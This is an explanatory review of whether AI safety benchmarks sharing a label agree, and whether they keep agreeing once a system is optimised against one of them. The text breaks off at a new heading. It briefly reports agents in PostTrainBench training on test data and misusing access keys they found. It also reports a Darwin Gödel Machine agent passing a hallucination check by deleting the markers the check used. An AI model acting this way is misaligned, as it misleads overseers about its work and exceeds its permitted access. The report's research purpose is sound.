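# Do AI safety metrics for the same property still agree when a system is optimised against one of them?

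## What would it mean for two safety metrics to measure the same property?

An AI safety metric is a procedure for scoring an AI system's behaviour on a safety-related property, such as honesty, bias or the refusal of dangerous requests. Researchers have published hundreds of them, usually as benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule), and many share a label. Whether metrics with the same label are interchangeable, as readers tend to assume, depends partly on whether they agree on existing models, and partly on whether they still agree once someone trains or selects a system to score well on one of them.

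Two metrics for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter its user or give way to them, produced opposite results for Google's Gemini. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three models changed their answers to mathematical and medical questions after an objection. Gemini had the highest rate, at 62.47%. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models people's accounts of personal problems and measured how much more often than human respondents the models soothed the user, avoided plain guidance or accepted the user's framing. Gemini was the least sycophantic overall. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites this reversal as a sign that researchers use one word for different behaviours.

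They are right about the word, but the reversal may also depend on the counting rule and the model versions. *SycEval* counted every changed answer as sycophantic, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one. If only changes from right to wrong count, Gemini's rate drops to 9.25%, which moves it from the worst of the three models to the best on the same transcripts. The papers also tested different versions of Gemini, 1.5-Pro in *SycEval* and 1.5-Flash in *ELEPHANT*, which may explain some of the gap.

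### Definitions

A **property** is what a metric is supposed to measure. Measurement theory, the study of how to turn concepts into numbers, calls it a construct. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) use a strict account on which a test measures a construct if and only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. On that account, two metrics measure the same property when differences in a single attribute of the models cause differences in both scores.

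Even a single metric can fail this standard. Stewart and colleagues examined HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful or copyrighted material on which a model passes by refusing. If the score reflected one general tendency to refuse, then one number per model, together with the characteristics of each request, should predict which models refuse which requests. Across 81 models, it predicted this rather poorly. A statistical model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out results better, with a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.258 against 0.322 for the best single-tendency version. A HarmBench score therefore probably combines several tendencies, and a second refusal metric could track one of them but not the others.

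A **metric** here means the full procedure: the test items, the scoring rule and the way scores are combined. Changing any of these makes a different metric, even if the name stays the same. Many metrics use a **judge**, a language model that scores another model's output. Researchers sometimes keep a stronger judge, or a panel of judges, only for checking. This is called a **reference judge**. Its verdicts are better evidence than an ordinary judge's, but they can still be wrong.

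The **target metric** is the metric that a training run or search is meant to raise. A **held-out metric** measures the same property but is not used in the training or search. **Optimisation pressure** is how strongly the process optimises for a higher score, and it can be increased by, for example, running more training steps or comparing more candidates. **Gain transfer** is the resulting change in the held-out metric. For example, if a laboratory trains a model until its refusal score on one benchmark rises from 60 to 90, and its score on a second refusal benchmark not used in training rises from 55 to 58, the gain transfer is 3 points.

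### Four kinds of agreement

A shared name is the weakest form of agreement between two metrics. It does not establish that they measure the same property, because specialists can disagree about which behaviours the name covers. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that 44 covered models openly giving way on checkable claims, while only one covered models quietly lowering their standards for a user. They also surveyed 106 experts, about 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. But the experts differed over which behaviours qualify. They reliably recognised flattery as sycophantic, but did not reliably recognise softened criticism or a comforting tone as such.

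A stronger form is **passive agreement**, in which two metrics similarly rank or score existing models that nobody has optimised for the comparison. The usual statistic for rankings is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Safety benchmarks with the same label often fall short of even passive agreement, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found for refusal and bias.

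A still stronger requirement is that the two metrics give the same verdict on each output. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias evaluation, compares a filter that searches answers for stock refusal phrases with a person reading the same answers. The filter flagged 67 answers in one dataset, and the reader confirmed 63 as refusals. The other four were substantive answers with a refusal phrase in the middle. The filter's precision was 94%, but all four errors were on prompts about North Koreans, and they included the only flagged answer from each of two models, Gemma 3 and Mistral. So the filter counted one refusal from each of these models where the reader counted none.

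Two metrics can rank models identically and still disagree about most of the answers. In the invented example below, four models each answer the same five harmful requests. Metric K counts an answer as a refusal if it contains an apology. Metric J uses a judge that counts an answer as a refusal if it withholds the requested help.

| Invented model | Answers K counts as refusals | Answers J counts as refusals | Score on K | Score on J | Opposite verdicts |
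|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1, 5 |

K and J give each model the same score, and so rank the models identically, but they disagree on 12 of the 20 answers. On request 1, every model apologises and then helps anyway; on request 5, every model withholds the help without apologising. If a developer trains model D to score well on K, the easiest change is to put an apology in front of every answer. This raises D's K score from 1/5 to 5/5 but leaves its J score at 1/5, which no one could have predicted from the original scores alone.

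**Agreement under optimisation**, the strongest of the four, means that raising the score on either metric also raises the score on the other. Cheng and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes close to testing this. They trained copies of Llama-3-8B against different kinds of sycophancy, using pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, and then scored each copy on all the kinds. Each score is the gap between the model's rate and that of human respondents, so zero means parity, and lower is better. On general advice questions, training against either validation (affirming users' feelings) or indirectness (avoiding clear guidance) also reduced the other. The original model scored 59 percentage points on validation and 73 on indirectness. Training against validation cut the validation score to −12 and the indirectness score to 36, while training against indirectness cut them to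 6 and −4.

Training against the acceptance of users' framing did not work. That gap was 30 points before training and 32 after, so we can't tell from this run whether an improvement in framing would have carried over to anything else. (The figures before training come from the full question set and those after it from a held-out part, so small differences mean little.) The successes also call for caution, because GPT-4o judged every kind of sycophancy, and a quirk in its judging could have made the scores move together.

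Two safety metrics would still agree under optimisation if they gave the same verdict on every output a model could produce and combined those verdicts in the same way. Researchers cannot check every possible output. They can only check whether the metrics agree on the outputs of existing models, and training changes which outputs a model gives.

### What one label can hide

The broadest evidence on reused metric names comes from *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. For each metric, it records what is scored, who or what does the scoring, and how the results are combined. Solanke found the same few names used for quite different procedures.

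Metrics with the same name can measure different things. Several benchmarks report an F1 score, a standard summary of how well a detector finds its targets, but one computes it over single factual claims and others over different classes of content. "Safety score" can mean that a model leaked no forbidden information, that it met a set of equally weighted personal safety needs, or that it passed a weighted medical test. Some refusal metrics reward a model for refusing harmful requests and others for not refusing safe ones, so a model that refuses everything would rank first on one kind of metric and last on the other.

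Two metrics with the same name can also use different methods to judge responses. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect a refusal: a search for set phrases, a small classifier trained for the purpose, and a general language model used as a judge. A reported "refusal rate" may come from any of them.

Two metrics can also differ in aggregation, the step that turns individual verdicts into one number. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in sets of three that posed the same task at different levels of biological risk. On the same answers, xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by plain refusal rate but first by Youden's J, a statistic that rises when a model refuses risky prompts and falls when it refuses harmless ones. A model that refused every prompt would have the highest possible refusal rate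 but score zero on Youden's J.

Threat models (assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do) also vary. Among attack success metrics, Solanke found some that count raw successes, some that count each successful strategy only once, and some that record how far a defence reduces the damage.

The catalogue also documents the opposite problem, in which metrics with different names use the same procedure. The benchmark NESSiE reports separate scores for safety, helpfulness and both together, all from the same paired test cases and the same keyword matching. Agreement between these scores is weak evidence that they measure the same property, because they share the same errors.

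Solanke shows qualitatively that the problem recurs, but doesn't fully count how many labels are reused with different meanings, so we can't tell from this work how common it is. A separate review partly supports Solanke's case. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. In each of the rest, a label presumably means whatever the benchmark's developers took it to mean.

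### When two attack success rates are comparable

People freely compare attack success rates. The rate is usually the share of an attacker's goals that are reached, rather than the share of attacks that work, as the name suggests, and studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison sound.

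One condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities the two rates estimate must be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The higher rate was based on the best of 392 responses per goal, and the lower rate on a single response. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 0.01 and *K* is 392, this probability is 0.98. The same model can therefore look almost safe in a study that uses one try per goal and almost defenceless in a study that uses 392.

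The other condition is measurement validity: each rate must be a good estimate of its underlying quantity. Judges are one source of trouble. If *α* is the true success rate, the rate a study should expect to report is

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two systems whose true rate is 0.50. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one system it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, which gives a reported rate of 0.46. On the other the figures are 0.90 and 0.30, and the reported rate is 0.60. Equal accuracy did not protect the comparison, because the judge made different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

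In practice, changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The test items can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had classed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two.

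Two scores from the same procedure are not always comparable. For example, they are not comparable if a developer adds the benchmark's questions to the training data between tests.

### When a score becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People who want a higher score, or a training process that rewards one, can raise the score without changing the property it is meant to measure. Separate formal accounts address when the law holds.

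When a system is optimised against one metric, that metric can rise without the property improving. A held-out metric may then stay flat, which at least exposes the problem. Or it may rise too because the two metrics share a flaw, such as a judge that gives high scores too easily. Agreement under optimisation is therefore evidence that both metrics respond to something in common, but not necessarily to the property they are meant to measure.

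Whether two metrics measure the same property matters in practice because people act on the scores. Stewart and colleagues note that benchmark scores feed into pre-release evaluations, procurement guidelines and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Weidener and colleagues observe that leading developers openly compete on metrics of excessive refusal and claim a lower rate with each generation of models.

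OpenAI reported changes to GPT-5 that were meant to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues point out that the model still does badly on *ELEPHANT*. Compared with the older GPT-4o, GPT-5 was less sycophantic on eight of the benchmark's 11 measures and more sycophantic on the other three, all of which concern accepting a user's framing. The two models differ in many ways, so this is not a controlled test, but it is the pattern one would expect if work against one form of sycophancy had carried over to some forms but not to another.

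A model can also develop a new fault as its score improves. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in longer conversations and scored resistance to pressure separately from appropriate warmth. Models told to put accuracy first tended to become cold and dismissive. A metric that covers only sycophancy would score that change as an improvement.

AI agents that run training themselves add to the pressure. PostTrainBench, one of the benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue, asks agents to improve a language model within a limited computing budget. Its scores measure general performance rather than safety, but the agents took shortcuts that would also work on safety metrics. They trained on the test data, downloaded models that others had already tuned, and misused access keys they had found. Training on the test data raises the target score but may not raise a held-out one.

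## Do safety metrics that share a label agree before anyone optimises against them?

Safety metrics that share a label often disagree even before anyone optimises against them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares 53 language models and finds that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank the models in unrelated orders, and sometimes in partly reversed ones. When two benchmarks do agree, the reason may be that they share a scoring method, not that they measure the same property. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence, and AI researchers have borrowed their way of handling it.

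### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a psychological test needs two kinds of support. **Convergent validity** is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same trait. **Discriminant validity** means that a test does not agree too closely with tests of other traits. One of their examples is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three parts of the test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31 but with parts of a general mental test at 0.29 to 0.48, so there was no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait.

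Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can make people's scores differ. Two tests may therefore agree because they share a trait or because they share a method. To tell which, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the **multitrait-multimethod matrix**. The matrix below comes from their paper. The traits are knowledge of mechanical facts and knowledge of electrical facts, and the methods are verbal and pictorial questions. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which estimate how well each test agrees with itself.

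| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The correlations for the same subject across the two formats are 0.61 and 0.51. Campbell and Fiske required such correlations to be clearly above zero, and these are. They also required them to exceed the correlations between tests that share neither subject nor format (0.45 and 0.49), which they do, though only just for electrical facts. But the correlations fail the third requirement, because they are lower than those between different subjects in the same format (0.63 and 0.64). The fourth requirement, that the subjects relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the format, is uninformative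 with only two subjects.

So the format of the questions mattered at least as much as their subject. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a little over 21% of the systematic variation in these scores came from format and a little over 11% from subject. Another 61% came from a general factor common to all four tests. That factor could be technical competence, motivation or skill at multiple-choice tests, and the matrix doesn't show which. In most of the published matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected, method accounted for more of the variation than trait did.

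They also placed reliability and validity on a continuum, where agreement between very similar methods shows reliability and agreement between very different methods shows validity. Two refusal benchmarks that use similar requests and the same judge are near the reliability end, so a high correlation between them is weak evidence that either measures refusal.

Researchers have seldom used the full matrix. According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, this is because it requires measuring every trait by every method and yields no single number for a test's validity. AI benchmarks also rarely fit the design, because different developers choose their items and scoring rules independently, so studies of these benchmarks have adapted the idea.

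### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, an early large comparison, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined the discriminant validity of safety benchmarks, meaning whether they measure anything other than general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and extracted the single component that explained the most variation between models, about 71%. They then correlated the models' scores on this component with their scores on each safety benchmark.

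About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues warned that such benchmarks make it easy to present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety, which they call "safetywashing". A benchmark can also be unrelated to capability and still measure safety poorly, so they did not treat a low correlation with capability as a sign of quality.

Their results also contain early evidence about metrics that share a label. Under several labels, one metric correlated strongly with capability and another did not. On every metric here, a higher score means safer behaviour. The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

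| Label | Metric that tracks capability | Correlation | Metric that does not | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | ETHICS (moral judgements) | 0.822 | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −0.499 |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with enough context | 0.768 | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.373 |
| Robustness | ANLI (deliberately difficult questions) | 0.815 | Human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 |
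| Calibration | Brier score | 0.955 | Root mean squared calibration error | 0.201 |

Calibration is the easiest case to explain, because the mathematics shows where the two metrics part. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The root mean squared error measures only the gap between the two. The Brier score, in the decomposition that Ren and colleagues use, adds a second term:

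Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*),

where *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is its accuracy at that confidence. Suppose one model is always 50% confident and right half the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, and since lower is better, the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but call it highly misleading for comparisons across models.

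### Rankings within one label

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* examines convergence as well as discrimination across 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. The researchers gave two benchmarks the same label if their developers described similar aims. This produced four capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety labels: refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), bias, ethics, privacy, detection of unsafe content, and unsafe behaviour. The study covers 53 models, and those with public weights range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters.

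The researchers excluded eight benchmarks because they did not trust the rankings, which left 48. On four of the eight, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, scores depended mostly on following formatting instructions. One of these, bAbI, had instructions to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed a two-word answer. On those 52, 47 of the models scored zero.

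The researchers then calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for each pair of benchmarks. On average, the correlation was 0.29 higher between benchmarks with the same capability label than between benchmarks with the same safety label. Within refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old, weak models were not responsible for it. Classifiers that judge whether a chain of thought is faithful also disagree with one another.

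Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that rank higher on one tend to rank lower on the other, even though both could be labelled "refusal".

The capability benchmarks did better on convergence but failed on discrimination because, excluding summarisation, two benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as well on average as two with the same label. Two reasoning benchmarks may therefore agree because both reflect general ability, much like the general factor in the tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, but by only 0.04 on average.

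A further test used the models' answers to individual questions. It relied on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the version used here, the probability that a model gets a question right is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's level on the underlying trait and *b* is the difficulty of the question. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula in two ways. One gave each model a single *θ* for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate *θ* for each. They fitted both versions to 80% of the answers and predicted the rest. If two benchmarks measure the same trait, the separate values should hardly improve the predictions.

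The measure of prediction quality was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate values raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label and 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label. The larger gain for safety pairs is consistent with the rankings, but both gains are small on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

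The item-level test covered only the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. It also assumes that each benchmark measures one trait, which Stewart and colleagues found doubtful for HarmBench, one of the 37. The researchers who ran the test acknowledge that this assumption probably fails for some benchmarks, and they treat a poor result as a reason to examine the benchmark more closely rather than discard it.

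They are similarly careful about the weak correlations between rankings. A safety property may have several dimensions, so two bias benchmarks could each measure a real part of bias and still rank models differently. They compare this to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. This is a good defence of the individual benchmarks, but it doesn't make them interchangeable, because a developer who reports only one leaves out whatever the other measures.

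### Agreement from a shared scoring format

Among the benchmarks for refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared label did. The researchers distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers checked against a fixed key, and free answers scored by a judge. They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a label and whether it shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they reduced the formats to two, judged and not judged, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for label.

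These figures probably overstate how well the study can separate format from property. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge, while none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The judged benchmarks may therefore resemble one another because they share a format or because they all concern refusal. The one refusal benchmark without a judge is a multiple-choice test from the SG-Bench collection. Its model rankings cluster with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with those of the judged refusal benchmarks. This supports the researchers' interpretation, but it is a single case.

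The bias benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because several of them score race and gender separately. This is closer to the design Campbell and Fiske wanted, in which several methods measure the same traits. If the benchmarks measured gender bias, gender scores from two different benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher within a benchmark than across benchmarks. A general tendency towards bias can't explain this, since it would also raise the agreement across benchmarks.

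A particular judge's quirks could also create agreement. To check, the researchers rescored four benchmarks with Llama-3.3-70B instead of their default judge, Qwen3-30B, and all their main results held. The findings are therefore unlikely to come from one judge's quirks, but they could still reflect errors that both judges make.

### A bias metric that tracks reasoning

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, consists of questions about people from different social groups. In one example from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct choice is "not answerable". A model might choose John because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

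BBQ accuracy, the share of correct choices, ranked models more like a reasoning benchmark than like the other bias benchmarks. Ignoring sign, its average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). To check the method, the researchers ran the same comparison on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. Its average correlation was at least 0.52 higher with benchmarks that share its label than with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks.

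The researchers' explanation, that poor reasoning leads models astray on ambiguous questions, may be incomplete. BBQ accuracy averages scores on ambiguous questions with scores on questions whose text supplies the answer. Ren and colleagues found that capable models did better on the second kind and, if anything, worse on the first. The link between BBQ accuracy and reasoning could therefore come mostly from the second kind, which BBQ's developers included as a contrast to the ambiguous questions. This is only a possibility because the two studies used different models, but scoring the two kinds separately would test it.

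The choice of metric matters because developers sometimes publish only BBQ accuracy as evidence about bias, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 and Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Opus 4.6, BBQ was one of two bias benchmarks.

### How small panels mislead

Many comparisons of safety metrics use far fewer than 53 models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) clearly illustrates the danger of such small samples with its own data. It compares benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent measures whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

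Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between safety on AgentHarm and specificity on R-Judge, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels safe. With only seven models, the correlation was −0.64. That looked like a trade-off, with models that avoid harmful tasks also raising more false alarms.

Chance can produce a swing of this size. If two rankings of *n* models are unrelated, their Spearman correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.14 for 53. A value of −0.64 from seven models is therefore only about one and a half standard deviations from zero. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

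Even the larger panel leaves the true relationship uncertain. Its 18 models came from only eight developers, and models from the same developer tend to resemble each other. Leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. The data no longer support a trade-off, but they don't establish that the two scores are unrelated. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU also weakened as models were added, from 0.85 with nine to 0.16 with 20.

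The disagreement between the benchmarks is visible in individual models, without any correlation. In these results from the 18-model panel, higher scores are safer.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, the worst on R-Judge specificity and the second worst on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

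Wang and colleagues expected the three benchmarks to disagree, since they measure different behaviours, and don't consider any of them invalid for that reason. They object to using one as a stand-in for the others under the broad label of agent safety. They did find agreement where the behaviours overlap. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, AgentHarm through multi-step tasks and the jailbreak test through chat. After adjustment for general knowledge, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and would extend below zero under favourable assumptions about two models with missing AgentHarm scores.

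### What existing models cannot show

A larger panel would make these correlations more precise, but they would still describe only the models that developers have chosen to build. Among those models, two scores can rise together because newer models are more capable or have had more safety training of every kind. Training against one metric may change much less about the model, and it rewards whatever raises the score, including behaviour that is rare or absent in the panel.

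Weak agreement before optimisation is also inconclusive. If nearly all models score close to the maximum, small chance differences determine their ranking, and two metrics for the same property can appear unrelated. When Wang and colleagues gave models the openly harmful prompts from a test called XSTest, every model refused between 83% and 100% of them. A ranking based on those scores would be of little use for predicting what happens to a model whose refusal rate starts much lower and rises through training.

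R-Judge shows that two scores can look similar on existing models and still diverge. Its official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of flagged records that are actually unsafe. An alternative is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on unsafe records and its accuracy on harmless ones. Across 20 models, the two scores had similar correlations with MMLU, 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy.

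But a model can get a respectable F1 score without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe has an F1 of 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge *π* is 0.527, which gives 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored had lower F1 scores, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Training any of them to label every record unsafe would raise its F1 to 0.690 and lower its balanced accuracy to 0.5, which is chance level.

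## Why can metrics that agree on ordinary systems come apart under optimisation?

A correlation between two metrics on existing systems is a guide to their correlation on optimised systems only if the optimised systems vary in the same way as the existing ones. A made-up pair of metrics, simple enough to work out exactly, shows how much this condition matters.

### Two metrics with a correlation of 0.8

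Suppose two metrics are meant to measure a system's substance, *v*, but are also affected by its style, *s*, which is irrelevant to substance. Metric A is *v* + *s*, and metric B is *v* − *s*. For instance, A might come from a judge that rewards confident prose, and B from a judge that penalises it. Among existing systems, *v* and *s* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, with a standard deviation of 3 for *v* and 1 for *s*.

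Because *v* and *s* are independent, their variances add, so each metric has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. The covariance of A and B is the variance of *v* minus the variance of *s*, or 9 − 1 = 8, so their correlation is 8/10 = 0.8. Each metric also has a correlation of 0.95 with *v*, so both are good measures of the property on these systems.

A developer who picks the best of 1,000 existing systems by A can expect it to score about 3.24 standard deviations above average on A, which is the expected maximum of 1,000 normal draws. Its expected score on B is 0.8 times as far above average, or about 2.59 standard deviations, and its substance should also be above average.

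Now suppose the developer has a search procedure that can change only style. Every point it adds to *s* raises A by one and lowers B by one. The existing systems are the same as before, so the correlation is still 0.8. The two cases differ only in which systems the optimiser can reach.

Much real training probably falls somewhere between. If substance varies among the candidates with standard deviation *a* and style with standard deviation *b*, the expected gain on B for each point gained on A is

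(*a*² − *b*²) / (*a*² + *b*²).

The figure is 0.8 for the existing systems. But fine-tuned copies of a single model might share nearly all their substance and differ mainly in style. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1 for these copies, the figure is −0.6, and choosing the best of 1,000 by A now lowers B.

| Optimisation for A | Change in *v* | Change in *s* | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
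| Best of 1,000 existing systems | +9.2 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +8.2 |
| Training that raises *v* and *s* equally | +3.0 | +3.0 | +6.0 | 0 |
| Best of 1,000 copies of one model | +0.7 | +2.9 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Search that changes only *s* | 0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | −3.0 |

With the copies of one model, substance improves slightly even though B falls. So a negative gain transfer shows that two metrics have diverged, but not that the system has got worse.

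### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which often occur together. The paper discusses a goal and an imperfect proxy for it, but the mechanisms also apply to two metrics if we treat the optimised metric as the proxy and the held-out metric as the goal.

In **regressional Goodhart**, selecting for a high score also selects for anything besides the target property that raises the score. The system that scores highest on A out of 1,000 existing systems has unusually high substance, but its style is also about one standard deviation above average, which raises its score on A and lowers it on B. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is fairly mild, since with normal distributions B gains 0.8 standard deviations for every one that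 A gains, however many candidates the developer compares.

Disagreement between metrics can look worse than it is, because two metrics may rank the leading models differently even when both have improved. Among the top 1% of existing systems by A, the correlation between A and B is only about 0.38, because these systems have similar A scores and style accounts for much of the remaining difference. Yet their average B score is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that when the distributions are normal, this correlation falls to zero as selection becomes stricter while the value of the goal keeps rising, an outcome they call benign.

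**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation produces systems so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose A rewards every caveat in an answer, while B rewards the first three and penalises the rest. The two metrics agree perfectly on models that never use more than three caveats. A model trained on A may learn to use 20, and B would penalise 17 of them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they can handle, which changes the relationship between measured wind and damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

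**Causal Goodhart** arises when someone intervenes on a system instead of choosing among existing ones. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, students take two tests whose scores correlate, partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores may rise on both tests, but the correlation between them will probably fall because test-taking skill, which affects both scores, now varies less. In the invented example, if every developer pushed *v* up to the same ceiling, A and B would both be high, but the remaining differences would come only from *s*, so the correlation between the metrics would be −1.

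Optimisation can also change something that accompanies quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a learned metric may give longer answers higher scores, and optimisation will then produce longer answers that are no better. A held-out metric that doesn't depend on length wouldn't improve.

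**Adversarial Goodhart** involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says this effect was unlikely in its experiments because its models were not capable enough, and that its results might not hold for more capable models. More recent systems have manipulated their tests. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 project in which AI agents modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a check for hallucinated tool use by removing the markers that the check relied on. This doesn't show that the agent had goals of its own, but the result was the same as if it had. A held-out metric that did not use the markers would have revealed the manipulation, but it would be less help against an agent that knew about both metrics and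 could manipulate both.

### Heavy-tailed errors

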